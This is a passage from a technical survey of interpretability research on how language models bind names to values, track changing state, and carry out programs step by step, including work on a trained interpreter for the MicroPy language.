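A pretrained language model has to keep track of names and values in ordinary sentences too. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model can recall from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt.

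Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID. It adds one label to its states for Alice and France, and another to its states for Bob and Thailand. For pair number k:

state at the name = f(name) + b(k)

state at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the words, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's. The label does not depend on either word, so this is a little like a compiler replacing variable names with slot numbers.

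If the labels really are separate vectors, it should be possible to exchange them and leave the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, in LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. The model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. These are the shares of answers that still matched the original text:

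| Intervention | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing evidence that only the match between the labels matters, because two changes that each ruin the answers on their own cancel out when combined.

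Labels from one task also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in prompts with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about the chance level of 33%. They then inserted labels estimated from the same task or a different one. Labels from the same task restored accuracy to 88%, labels from sentences about people's favourite foods to 80%, labels from sentences about coloured shapes to 71%, and labels from short biographies to only 47%. The model can also use the altered pairs in further reasoning. In a harder test on LLaMA-65b, the prompt gave a favourite colour for the resident of each city, so the model had to go from person to country to city to colour. Exchanging the countries' labels reduced how often the model gave the original answer for the first person from 73% to 25%.

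Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested in two families used such labels, and the interventions worked better in larger models. Unlike slot numbers, the labels lie in a continuous space, where mixtures of labels also work as labels and the model has trouble telling apart labels that are close together. Models can also link names to values without separate labels. In a multiple-choice task where the options came before the question, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored each letter directly with the text of its option.

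### Carrying a place in the list

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that do the matching. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

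1. At the earlier mention of box F, the first group collects information about that part of the list.
2. At the F in the question, the second group fetches this information.
3. The third group carries it to the last token.
4. The fourth group uses it to find "apple" and copies the word.

To check whether these heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The model's accuracy stayed at 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. When they kept the same number of randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy was about zero.

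Prakash and colleagues found that the heads in the middle of this chain carry the box's position in the list, such as "first" or "third", rather than the box's letter or the object inside it. They tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect at a time.

In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's rotary position encodings to change the apparent positions of names and countries in the text, and the answers barely changed. This result is compatible with the previous one because a mark meaning "second pair" can become part of a state when the model first reads the text and stay with that state even if an experimenter moves it. Binding IDs may well be marks of this sort.

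The same circuit still worked after further training. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82% on the box questions, and 72 to 73% using only the original 72 heads. Their own circuits had 175 heads and roughly contained the original one, so fine-tuning apparently improved and extended an existing mechanism. The original model still tracked the boxes unreliably, getting a third of these questions wrong with only seven boxes and no changes to their contents.

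### Looking up a pointer, then following it

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail and in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They studied how models track what characters in a story believe. In a simplified example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither sees the other, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

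One proposed mechanism is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload forward to the later token. The reference information here consists of marks for "first" and "second", called ordering IDs.

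The model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks in a row:

| Layers | Token | What its state contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | Marks for "second character" and "second object" |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | Copies of both marks as an address, with "second drink" as the payload |
| 34–52 | Final colon | "Second drink", fetched by the first lookback |
| After 56 | Final colon | "Coffee", fetched by the second lookback |

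The first lookback fetches another pointer, and the second follows it to the word. Together they form a very short chain of dereferencing steps.

The best evidence comes from an intervention by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". They then copied the state at the final colon from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the state already held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the state evidently stood for "first drink", which was beer in the original story. It can't have held the word itself, because the model would then have answered "tea".

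Another test shows that the address and the pointer have to match. Some stories say explicitly that one character can observe the other, which changes what the first character knows. Copying the state of that sentence from another story had an effect on its own only in layers 10 to 23, and copying the states of the later tokens did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither copy had an effect alone, but copying both did. Replacing only one left the pointer without a matching address.

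Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The stories also had only two characters and two objects, so the model only had to tell "first" from "second".

### What happens when the list gets longer

In a list of 20 items, "first" and "last" are still easy to represent, but "eleventh" might be hard to tell from "twelfth". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models do lose precision in the middle of a list and compensate with two other ways of finding the answer.

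One experiment used pairs of prompts in which each method would give a different result. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers then copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the first, just before the model would retrieve the answer.

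| Mechanism | What the copied state refers to | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second statement | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie itself, wherever it occurs | Pie |
| None of these | | Tea |

The reflexive mechanism exists because information flows only forwards. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, but the state at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". The model doesn't need to know the answer already, because it gets this pointer from "tea" and then uses it to find "Tim".

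Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied state held the answer itself or only a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. Copying the state at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", because the first prompt had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Copying it one layer later did, so by then the state contained the word.

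When Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, was given a list of 20 statements, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. It accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where many of the other answers came from a neighbouring statement. The lexical mechanism took over when the question asked for the last item in a statement, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

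Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for how strongly the model favours the answer from each statement i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ) + [u if i = l] + [v if i = r]

Here p, l and r are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is larger for positions in the middle of the list. The other two terms are spikes, each at a single statement, and w, u and v are weights. They fitted the formula to the averaged results of 150 interventions for each of 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and kept part of the data for testing.

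The formula's predicted probabilities scored an average of 0.95, where 1 is an exact match with the model's. A purely positional account, which puts all the probability on statement p, averaged 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all the statements as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a spike lowered the score to about 0.85, so the positional signal really is blurred. Removing the positional term instead lowered it to 0.67.

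The pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested two of these models on ten tasks, including one about variables holding Python dictionaries. Earlier studies had found a mostly positional mechanism because their lists were short. As the list grew from 3 to 20 statements, the positional mechanism became steadily less effective in the middle of the list.

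Adding filler sentences between the statements made little difference until the text was about ten times as long, but then the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on the blurred positional one. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. This could help explain why language models often miss details in the middle of long texts.

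In an ordinary prompt, all the mechanisms indicate the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues intervened so that two of them indicated the same item, the model consistently selected that item. The mixture of mechanisms therefore works well most of the time, but it becomes less reliable when one signal weakens and another is too imprecise to replace it.

### Variables in real code

The experiments above use artificial sentences, and the same things are harder to show in real programs. Ravulapalli and Chadha, whose work on lists of names and tasks came up earlier, also trained probes to read the final values of variables in Python code from two standard benchmarks. They ran the programs to find the true values.

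In three of four code models, the probes were not clearly more accurate than guessing among the few values that usually appear in a program's text. Such guessing would be right about 31% of the time, and the probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate. They were 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among ten possible values, but a probe might achieve this by only detecting which values appear in the prompt.

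Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the models' mistakes by pushing the internal state towards the value that the probe had found. As a control, they pushed it towards a wrong value. In all 18 runs with artificial lists, the wrong push did harm, as expected. With real code, the wrong push corrected some mistakes in every model. In the model with the clearest results, the right push corrected 49% of mistakes and the wrong push 33%. Some of the benefit with real code must therefore come from disturbing the state at all, so that experiment can't show that the model uses the value the probe found.

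A task with boxes gave a similar result. Probes could read a box's original contents 54 to 87% of the time, but could read its contents after later changes only 0 to 29% of the time.

These failures may be due to the method. One further test, on a code benchmark, had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, fewer than the planned minimum of 40. Probes succeeded on simpler Python programs, where the models had to track a variable's value through the code. When any of six models gave a wrong answer, a probe could recover the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the visible values. But the probes never did better than the models' own output scores. The right value had the second-highest score in 29 to 41% of cases, so the models had tracked the variable but scored another answer slightly higher.

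Programmers also need to know what a variable is for. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied eleven variable roles from research on the psychology of programming. A "stepper" goes through a predictable series of values, like a loop counter. A "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. The team wrote rules that labelled these roles automatically in 126,926 files of real code in five languages, then trained probes on the internal states of five models.

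The probes reached an average precision of 0.90 on pairs of similar variables, only one of which had a certain role (chance would be 0.50). Giving the variable a neutral name hardly changed their performance, so they weren't just relying on names like `total`. But some roles are obvious from the surrounding text. For most-wanted holders, a simple classifier that used only strings of characters in the code scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes.

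A stricter test used small edits that removed a variable's role, such as changing the update that made it a running total. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81 to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the text classifier. So the probes do respond to what the code does, but they still classified 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the old role. In this test, the probes were close to chance on the variable's own token. Information about the role appeared by the end of the statement, after the model had read the operation.

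The attempts to control roles were much less successful. Vasson and colleagues removed directions associated with a role from three models' internal states while the models wrote code. In the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 15 of those. Across the three models, removing role directions did not clearly produce more changes that left the program working than removing random directions did. The models contain information about roles, but nobody has yet shown that they rely on these directions when they write code. A model could also represent that a variable holds a running total without representing the total itself.

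### Memory, or several cues that resemble it?

In a computer's memory, an address identifies exactly one cell, every cell is equally easy to reach, and reading a cell returns only its contents. How closely do trained models match this?

Models do use pointers, in the sense of internal states that refer to something elsewhere in the text and do not yet contain it. The "beer" answer and the failure to say "cod" both show such states. Feng and Steinhardt's labels can be swapped without changing the words, so at least in short lists a model can represent a link separately from the things it connects. Anyone who attributes all of this to familiar word associations has to explain the results of those interventions.

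The comparison with computer memory fits the evidence from longer lists less well. The positional mechanism sometimes retrieves the value next to the right one, whereas a program that reads cell 11 doesn't get the contents of cell 12. Values in the middle of the list are also harder to retrieve than those at the ends. The lexical mechanism searches by name, as a Python dictionary does, while the positional one works more like an array index. A programmer would choose one of these, but the models use both and add their scores.

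Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, offers a theoretical reason to expect this, comparing attention to a family of methods that store linked pairs in long vectors and return approximate answers on lookup. Attention is approximate in the same way because it mixes values. If two keys score 5 and 3 for the same query, the softmax function gives them 88% and 12% of the attention, so the result is mostly the right value. If they score 5 and 4.5, the split is 62% to 38%, and the two values interfere. The lookup avoids this interference only if the keys are very different from one another and the attention is concentrated. Constructed interpreters meet these conditions by design, but trained models may not.

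Pretrained models are therefore better described as using several overlapping cues. Each cue can work like a pointer, and together they usually act like a memory. The case for a real memory is stronger in Wu and colleagues' small model, because its general procedure worked on chains much longer than any in its training data. But its task was far easier, with 26 names, ten values and nothing else to learn.

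In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism became more effective as the models grew, so larger models may track values more precisely. Current models could also be considerably more precise, since all the pretrained models in these binding experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The intervention studies of pretrained models gave each name only one value, so they didn't test whether a model can replace an old value with a new one, as most programming languages allow.

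## Do models carry out a program step by step?

In the binding experiments on pretrained models, each name kept the value it started with. A running program keeps changing its values, and each change can depend on the one before. A transformer has to compute those changes within the layers of a single forward pass or write intermediate results into the text.

### How many steps fit in one forward pass

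Imagine a shell game with five cups, in which someone keeps swapping two of them. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turn this kind of game into Python sessions, roughly like this one:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(c)
```

The first swap moves the 1 to `b`, the second moves it to `c`, and the last line prints 1. Tracking the swaps takes very little memory. Five values have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track any number of swaps. But the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out that problems of this kind are difficult for a machine of fixed depth.

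Depth here means the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Every forward pass goes through the same layers, so a longer text gives a transformer more positions to work on at once but no more depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain the consequences using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and one type, the majority gate, outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. If a transformer's numbers have limited precision (about log n bits for an input of length n), a single forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC0.

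Tracking five cups is almost certainly outside TC0. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, a class of circuits that have two-input gates and whose depth can grow in proportion to log n. If constant-depth TC0 circuits could track five cups through sequences of any length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a "widely believed conjecture" that they differ. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that tracking a chess game is at least as hard as tracking five cups, because a five-cup problem can be encoded as a chess position and a list of moves, with the final board giving the answer.

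This result is about growth, so it can't be used to work out how many steps a particular network can manage. To measure that, He and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. During training, each network received the correct running result at every position. A network with two layers learned to track about the first 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The eight-layer network tracked almost 14 rearrangements per layer, so it can't have been using a separate layer for each one.

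### Combining rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how language models keep track of three or five objects as they are rearranged. They fine-tuned models, mainly the small pretrained Pythia-160M, on about 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements. The models had to give the current arrangement after each rearrangement. A model that used one layer per step would need about 100 layers.

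The models instead learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements. Two swaps in a row amount to a single, larger rearrangement, and a network can work this out without knowing how the objects started. For four rearrangements, r1 to r4, the positions in the text hold:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
| After layer 1 | r1 | r1 r2 | r2 r3 | r3 r4 |
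| After layer 2 | r1 | r1 r2 | r1 r2 r3 | r1 r2 r3 r4 |

In layer 2, position 4 copies "r1 r2" from position 2 and combines it with its own "r3 r4". Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements a position can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on the result being the same however the rearrangements are grouped.

Some models learned a different mechanism, the parity-associative algorithm, which starts with a shortcut for finding the parity of the final arrangement. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A network can find the final arrangement's parity by counting the odd rearrangements, which attention can do in a few layers. This rules out half the possible arrangements, and the network then finds the right one by combining neighbouring rearrangements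 as before.

Li and colleagues used interchange interventions to tell the mechanisms apart. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the correct answer, then restored the original internal states at one layer for the first few positions. If this brought back the original answer, the information was still in those positions. In a step-by-step mechanism, the information would move one position further with each layer. In the trained models, the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially. The two mechanisms also differed in other ways:

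| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring part of the sequence at a middle layer | Original answer returns only once the stretch is long enough | Some shorter stretches bring back the arrangement except for its parity |
| Probing for parity | Fails, or works only at the last layer | Works from early layers |
| Attention | Tree-like pattern in later layers | Some early heads focus on odd rearrangements |
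| Sequences longer than in training | Parity and arrangement fail at the same length | Parity stays right for longer |
| Order of learning | Parity and arrangement together | Parity first |

Models that learned the associative algorithm usually handled long sequences better than those that learned the parity-associative one. Which algorithm a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they were not. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

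He and colleagues saw a similar preference for counting. Their four-layer networks got every answer right on sequences of 128 additions modulo 60, where order makes no difference, without writing any steps. On another task, they got only a quarter of the answers right, the score they would get by working out the part that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest. A circuit of constant depth can solve that task completely, so training fell short of what the architecture allows.

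Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step execution in any model, although they note that their tests can rule out mechanisms more firmly than they can confirm them. The associative algorithm is a valid method, but it works because two rearrangements always combine into a third that is no more complicated. Lines of ordinary code, with conditions that depend on earlier values, often don't combine so simply, so we can't assume that models use the same method for them.

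### Applying the changes all at once

On tasks written in natural language, pretrained models seem to use a cruder method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. The prompt ended with a question about what one box contained. The main experiments used CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on code.

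At the last token, probes found the locations of under 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, compared with 12% by chance. They should have been able to find every location if the model updated a full record of the boxes as it read. For the box in the question, though, probes could detect whether an object was inside almost 90% of the time (chance was 50%). Probes couldn't recover the updated contents from the instructions. The box's earlier contents also didn't appear in earlier layers and its later contents in later ones, as they would if the model applied the changes in order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers everything relevant at once, only after the question.

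This method makes removal awkward. When the text removes an object, the model marks the word for that object with a kind of tag that later makes it a less likely answer. The tag applies to the object everywhere, whatever box the instruction named. The standard test can't reveal this because each object exists in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of prompt, and counted how often the models wrongly left an object out:

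| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B wrong | Llama-3.1-70B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both have a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | Box 3 still has its pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

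Erasing the tag from CodeLlama's internal state restored the missing object in 66% of failures in the first situation and 73% in the second. In the third, it did so in only 24%, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

An interpreter that executed "remove the hat from box 0" would look in box 0 and leave box 3 alone. The tag gives the same result in the standard test, which includes none of the three situations in the table, so high accuracy can hide this shortcut too. The larger model handled the third situation almost perfectly, so it must use something besides the tag. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

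Unlike the models trained on rearrangements, these models didn't combine the instructions. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the text names every object, so the model can pick out names instead of working out a new state.

### Counting open brackets

Programs also need to track nested structure, such as a function that calls another function. Interpreters do this with a stack, and small transformers can learn something that resembles part of one. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers to predict which brackets could come next in strings with up to six kinds of bracket. Each kind has to balance separately, so "([)]" is valid. Probes could read the number of open brackets of each kind from the transformers' internal states. The same probing method also worked on a bracket-checking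 network whose algorithm is known because it was compiled with Tracr. But Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the trained transformers used these counts.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested this by removing the information. Singh took the main direction w that a probe used to read the depth and subtracted it from the network's final state h:

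h′ = h − (w · h)w

When Singh removed the direction associated with bracket depth, the share of strings that the network handled correctly throughout fell from 100% to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the output depends on the depth direction. However, Singh removed it only just before the network produced its answer, and did not test how the network had computed the depth. Any successful network needs something like this information about depth at that point, because a closing bracket is valid exactly when the depth is above zero.

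The term "stack" also overstates what the task requires. Each kind of bracket has its own stack, so all the items on a given stack are identical and the network only needs to compute the stack's height. An interpreter's stack has to preserve different values in the right order. A single layer of attention can compute the height by counting all the brackets at once, so the result is not evidence that the network pushes and pops them one by one.

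### Writing the steps down

When a model writes an intermediate result, the next forward pass can start from it, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the amount of text. A number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems like the five cups. A few written tokens are not enough, since *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proves that a transformer stays within TC0 if it writes only about log n tokens for an input of length n.

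In experiments by He and colleagues, small networks reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128 when the networks wrote down the running result after every rearrangement. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 arrangements.

They also trained networks to write only every second result, or to leave larger gaps. All of these networks did no better than guessing. Limited depth probably doesn't explain the failure with small gaps, because a four-layer network could track about 30 rearrangements in one pass when it received the right result at every position. Training also seems to work much better when the text shows every step.

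Siems and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their Python sessions, in which only occasional print statements give clues to the current state. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. It learned to track swaps of two variables when the session printed something after every command, but did worse as the printouts became rarer. It failed to learn sessions that rearranged all five variables at once. Real code rarely prints its variables, so transformers may learn little about tracking them from ordinary training data.

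A different architecture succeeded. DeltaNet, a kind of recurrent network, carries a state from token to token and multiplies it at each step by the matrix

A = I − βkkᵀ

where k is a vector of length 1. For a state of two numbers, β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2 give

A = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps the two numbers. DeltaNet's original version limits β to 1, which makes an exact swap impossible. With the limit raised to 2, the network learned to track five variables in all five training runs, and it handled longer sessions than it had trained on. A transformer of the same size did not learn the task. In the successful network, one head in layer 12 usually set β close to 2, and limiting β in that head alone ruined its accuracy. Training can therefore produce a network that carries out swaps one after another, if the architecture gives it a state to update.

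### Learning from execution traces

Researchers have long tried to improve transformers' results by training them on execution traces. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out the lines a Python function visits and the values of its variables along the way. They found that writing this record, which they called a scratchpad, gave better results than predicting the function's output directly.

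*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta later did this on a much larger scale. Its Code World Model, released by Meta in 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on traces from more than 120 million Python functions, along with traces from code repositories and programming contests. Each trace alternates between a line of code and the values of the variables at that point. The model can predict a program's execution line by line without running it.

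Programmers rarely want to see every line, so Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger. The user can tell the model to enter a function, skip over it, run to its end, or continue to a chosen line. To train the models, the researchers recorded the execution of real programs, arranged the states in a tree of function calls, and treated each command as a move through that tree. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each main command.

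The models can also work backwards from a later program state to an earlier one. Often, many earlier states could have led to the same later state (two numbers that add up to 8 could be 5 and 3 or 6 and 2), so the model proposes a plausible one. CruxEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, tests both directions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.2 at predicting outputs and 66.5 at finding inputs, while a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 57.7 and 53.6. Both models are fairly small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show how well the leading models can predict a program's output without tools.

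If the user asks for the state 50 lines later, the model has to produce it without writing out the lines in between, so its depth again limits what it can compute. It may still do well if the code is familiar or the result is easy to guess, but it has to fit an unfamiliar calculation into the same few layers.

### A trained interpreter for MicroPy

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to train an interpreter. Its transformer, with 10 layers and 59.5 million parameters, executes MicroPy, a small language with functions, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, so programs have to represent numbers as lists of bits and add them bit by bit.

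The prompt contains the definitions of the functions and expressions, the current variable bindings, any changes to attributes, and the work still to be done. The model writes the next step, which either looks something up or simplifies an expression. Suppose that `foo` and `bar` both simply return their argument `x`. To evaluate `foo(bar(obj1))`, the model goes roughly through these stages:

| Unfinished work | Next move |
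|---|---|
| `foo(bar(obj1))` | Start on the argument of `foo` |
| `foo(...)`, waiting for `bar(obj1)` | Fetch the definition of `bar` and bind `x` to `obj1` |
| `foo(...)`, waiting for `x`, where `x` is `obj1` | Look up `x` |
| `foo(obj1)` | Fetch the definition of `foo` and bind `x` to `obj1` |
| `x`, where `x` is `obj1` | Look up `x` |
| `obj1` | Finished |

The unfinished work determines the next step, so it acts as a program counter. The model does the dereferencing itself, and it has to find the latest value when an attribute has changed several times.

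By the time the table reaches `foo(obj1)`, software has removed the work on `bar` using a method called PENCIL. Suppose the context consists of earlier text α, a marker that opens a call, some working β, and a result γ with a marker that closes the call. PENCIL keeps only α followed by γ. The length of the context then depends on how much the program needs to remember at one time, rather than on how many steps it has taken. The rule is mechanical and doesn't determine what the program should do next.

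Xu and colleagues generated the training programs at random and limited each program's trace to 128 lines. The programs performed no useful task. Random programs rarely produce some of the situations that an interpreter has to handle, such as a particular combination of nested conditions and function calls. Xu and colleagues therefore used a second generator that started from such a situation, built a program that would reach it, and kept only the relevant step. Training took about a week on one machine with eight graphics processors and used about 500 billion tokens.

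They then tested the model on 252 programs that people had written. These copied or flipped bits, added and multiplied numbers of 2 to 10 bits, or worked on small satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that meet a list of conditions. The longest execution, a multiplication, had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the limit in training.

The model got every token right in all 224,708 steps of these executions. It always chose the most likely token, so running it on its own output would give the same steps and the correct final result. The model had learned a set of small operations that it could use in new programs. It can't have succeeded by recognising whole programs, because the test programs differed a lot from the random ones.

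Because each step was short, the model could apply familiar operations many more times than before without reading unusually long texts. The largest prompt in these tests had 2,197 tokens, well within the model's 4,096-token window. The model cannot run a program whose memory does not fit in this window. The vocabulary also has a fixed number of names for objects and attributes. All the results come from one training run and one language, and Xu and colleagues stress that they have not proved the model correct for programs of every length.

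The training data also had to cover the right situations. Xu and colleagues describe two failures by versions of the model that they trained on thinner data:

- The model had to copy a list of 52 changes to attributes, longer than any it had written in training. It wrote `obj182` where it should have written `obj47`, then copied the rest correctly. The result looked perfectly valid.
- No function in the training data had an empty argument list. On a program with such a function, the model got 7 tokens wrong in 3,544 lines of trace, and the program failed.

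The main model's training data covered both situations, and that model handled these examples correctly. An ordinary interpreter would not need examples of an empty argument list, because its rule for function calls would cover that case. The trained model's rules seem to be general within the range of situations in its training data, and the language's designers were well placed to know what that range should include.

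They also gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, the source code for MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 of the steps. It got 72.6% exactly right. But it could use tools and chose to write its own MicroPy simulator in Python, and mistakes in that simulator caused the errors. The score therefore measures how accurately it rebuilt the interpreter, not how well a large language model can execute MicroPy by itself.

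With MicroPy, Xu and colleagues showed that ordinary next-token training can produce a working interpreter. Until then, researchers had mostly built such interpreters by calculating the weights. The trained interpreter needs outside software to erase finished work, but that software does much less than in Schuurmans's first universal computer, where it looked up every value.

### Does the model use what it has written?

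In the MicroPy interpreter, written values clearly work as variables. PENCIL erases the earlier working, so when the model looks up `x`, it can get the value only from the binding in the text. A model that reasons in ordinary language can still read the original question, so it might recompute a value or recall the answer without using the written steps.

He and colleagues tested whether models use their written reasoning by altering the finished reasoning of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and making them answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. The models' answers therefore depended on the reasoning text, but this result alone doesn't show which parts of it they used.

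Cutting the reasoning short gives a better idea. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Answer already appears in it | Model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model's accuracy stayed slightly below the share of problems whose answer was already in the text. Partial working apparently did little to help the model finish a problem without writing out the remaining steps.

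Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33 to 45% of the shuffled texts. The models apparently found the sentence that stated the answer and copied it, which is a lookup of only the last value. Sentence order presumably mattered while the model was writing, since later steps build on earlier ones, but an experiment on finished reasoning can't show this.

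A more precise test would change one value and let the model continue. If the model carries out the program step by step, changing `a = 3` to `a = 7` in its reasoning should change every later line that depends on `a` and no others. This would be the textual equivalent of an interchange intervention. It could also distinguish a model that uses the new value from one that corrects it by going back to the question. Filler and shuffling change too much at once to separate these cases.

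He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the five-object problem in words, as a series of rotations with a table showing the result of each one. When Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning, it got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without written steps, or with filler in their place, no model got more than 3% right, even with four rotations.

These models failed without written steps because they had not learned to follow the rotations internally. Four rotations are too few for the depth limit to explain the failure, since a two-layer network trained for the task can track about eight rearrangements in one pass. Qwen3 also did just as badly on a version that requires only addition modulo 60, which has no such limit.

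## Do models have a reusable set of instructions?

The MicroPy interpreter learned a set of small operations and used them in programs unlike those it had trained on, but ordinary language models learn from text that nobody designed to teach them operations. RASP's primitives describe what any transformer's parts can do, and training might also combine these into larger operations, such as "capitalise" or "add". An interpreter would need to apply such operations to new data and in new combinations.

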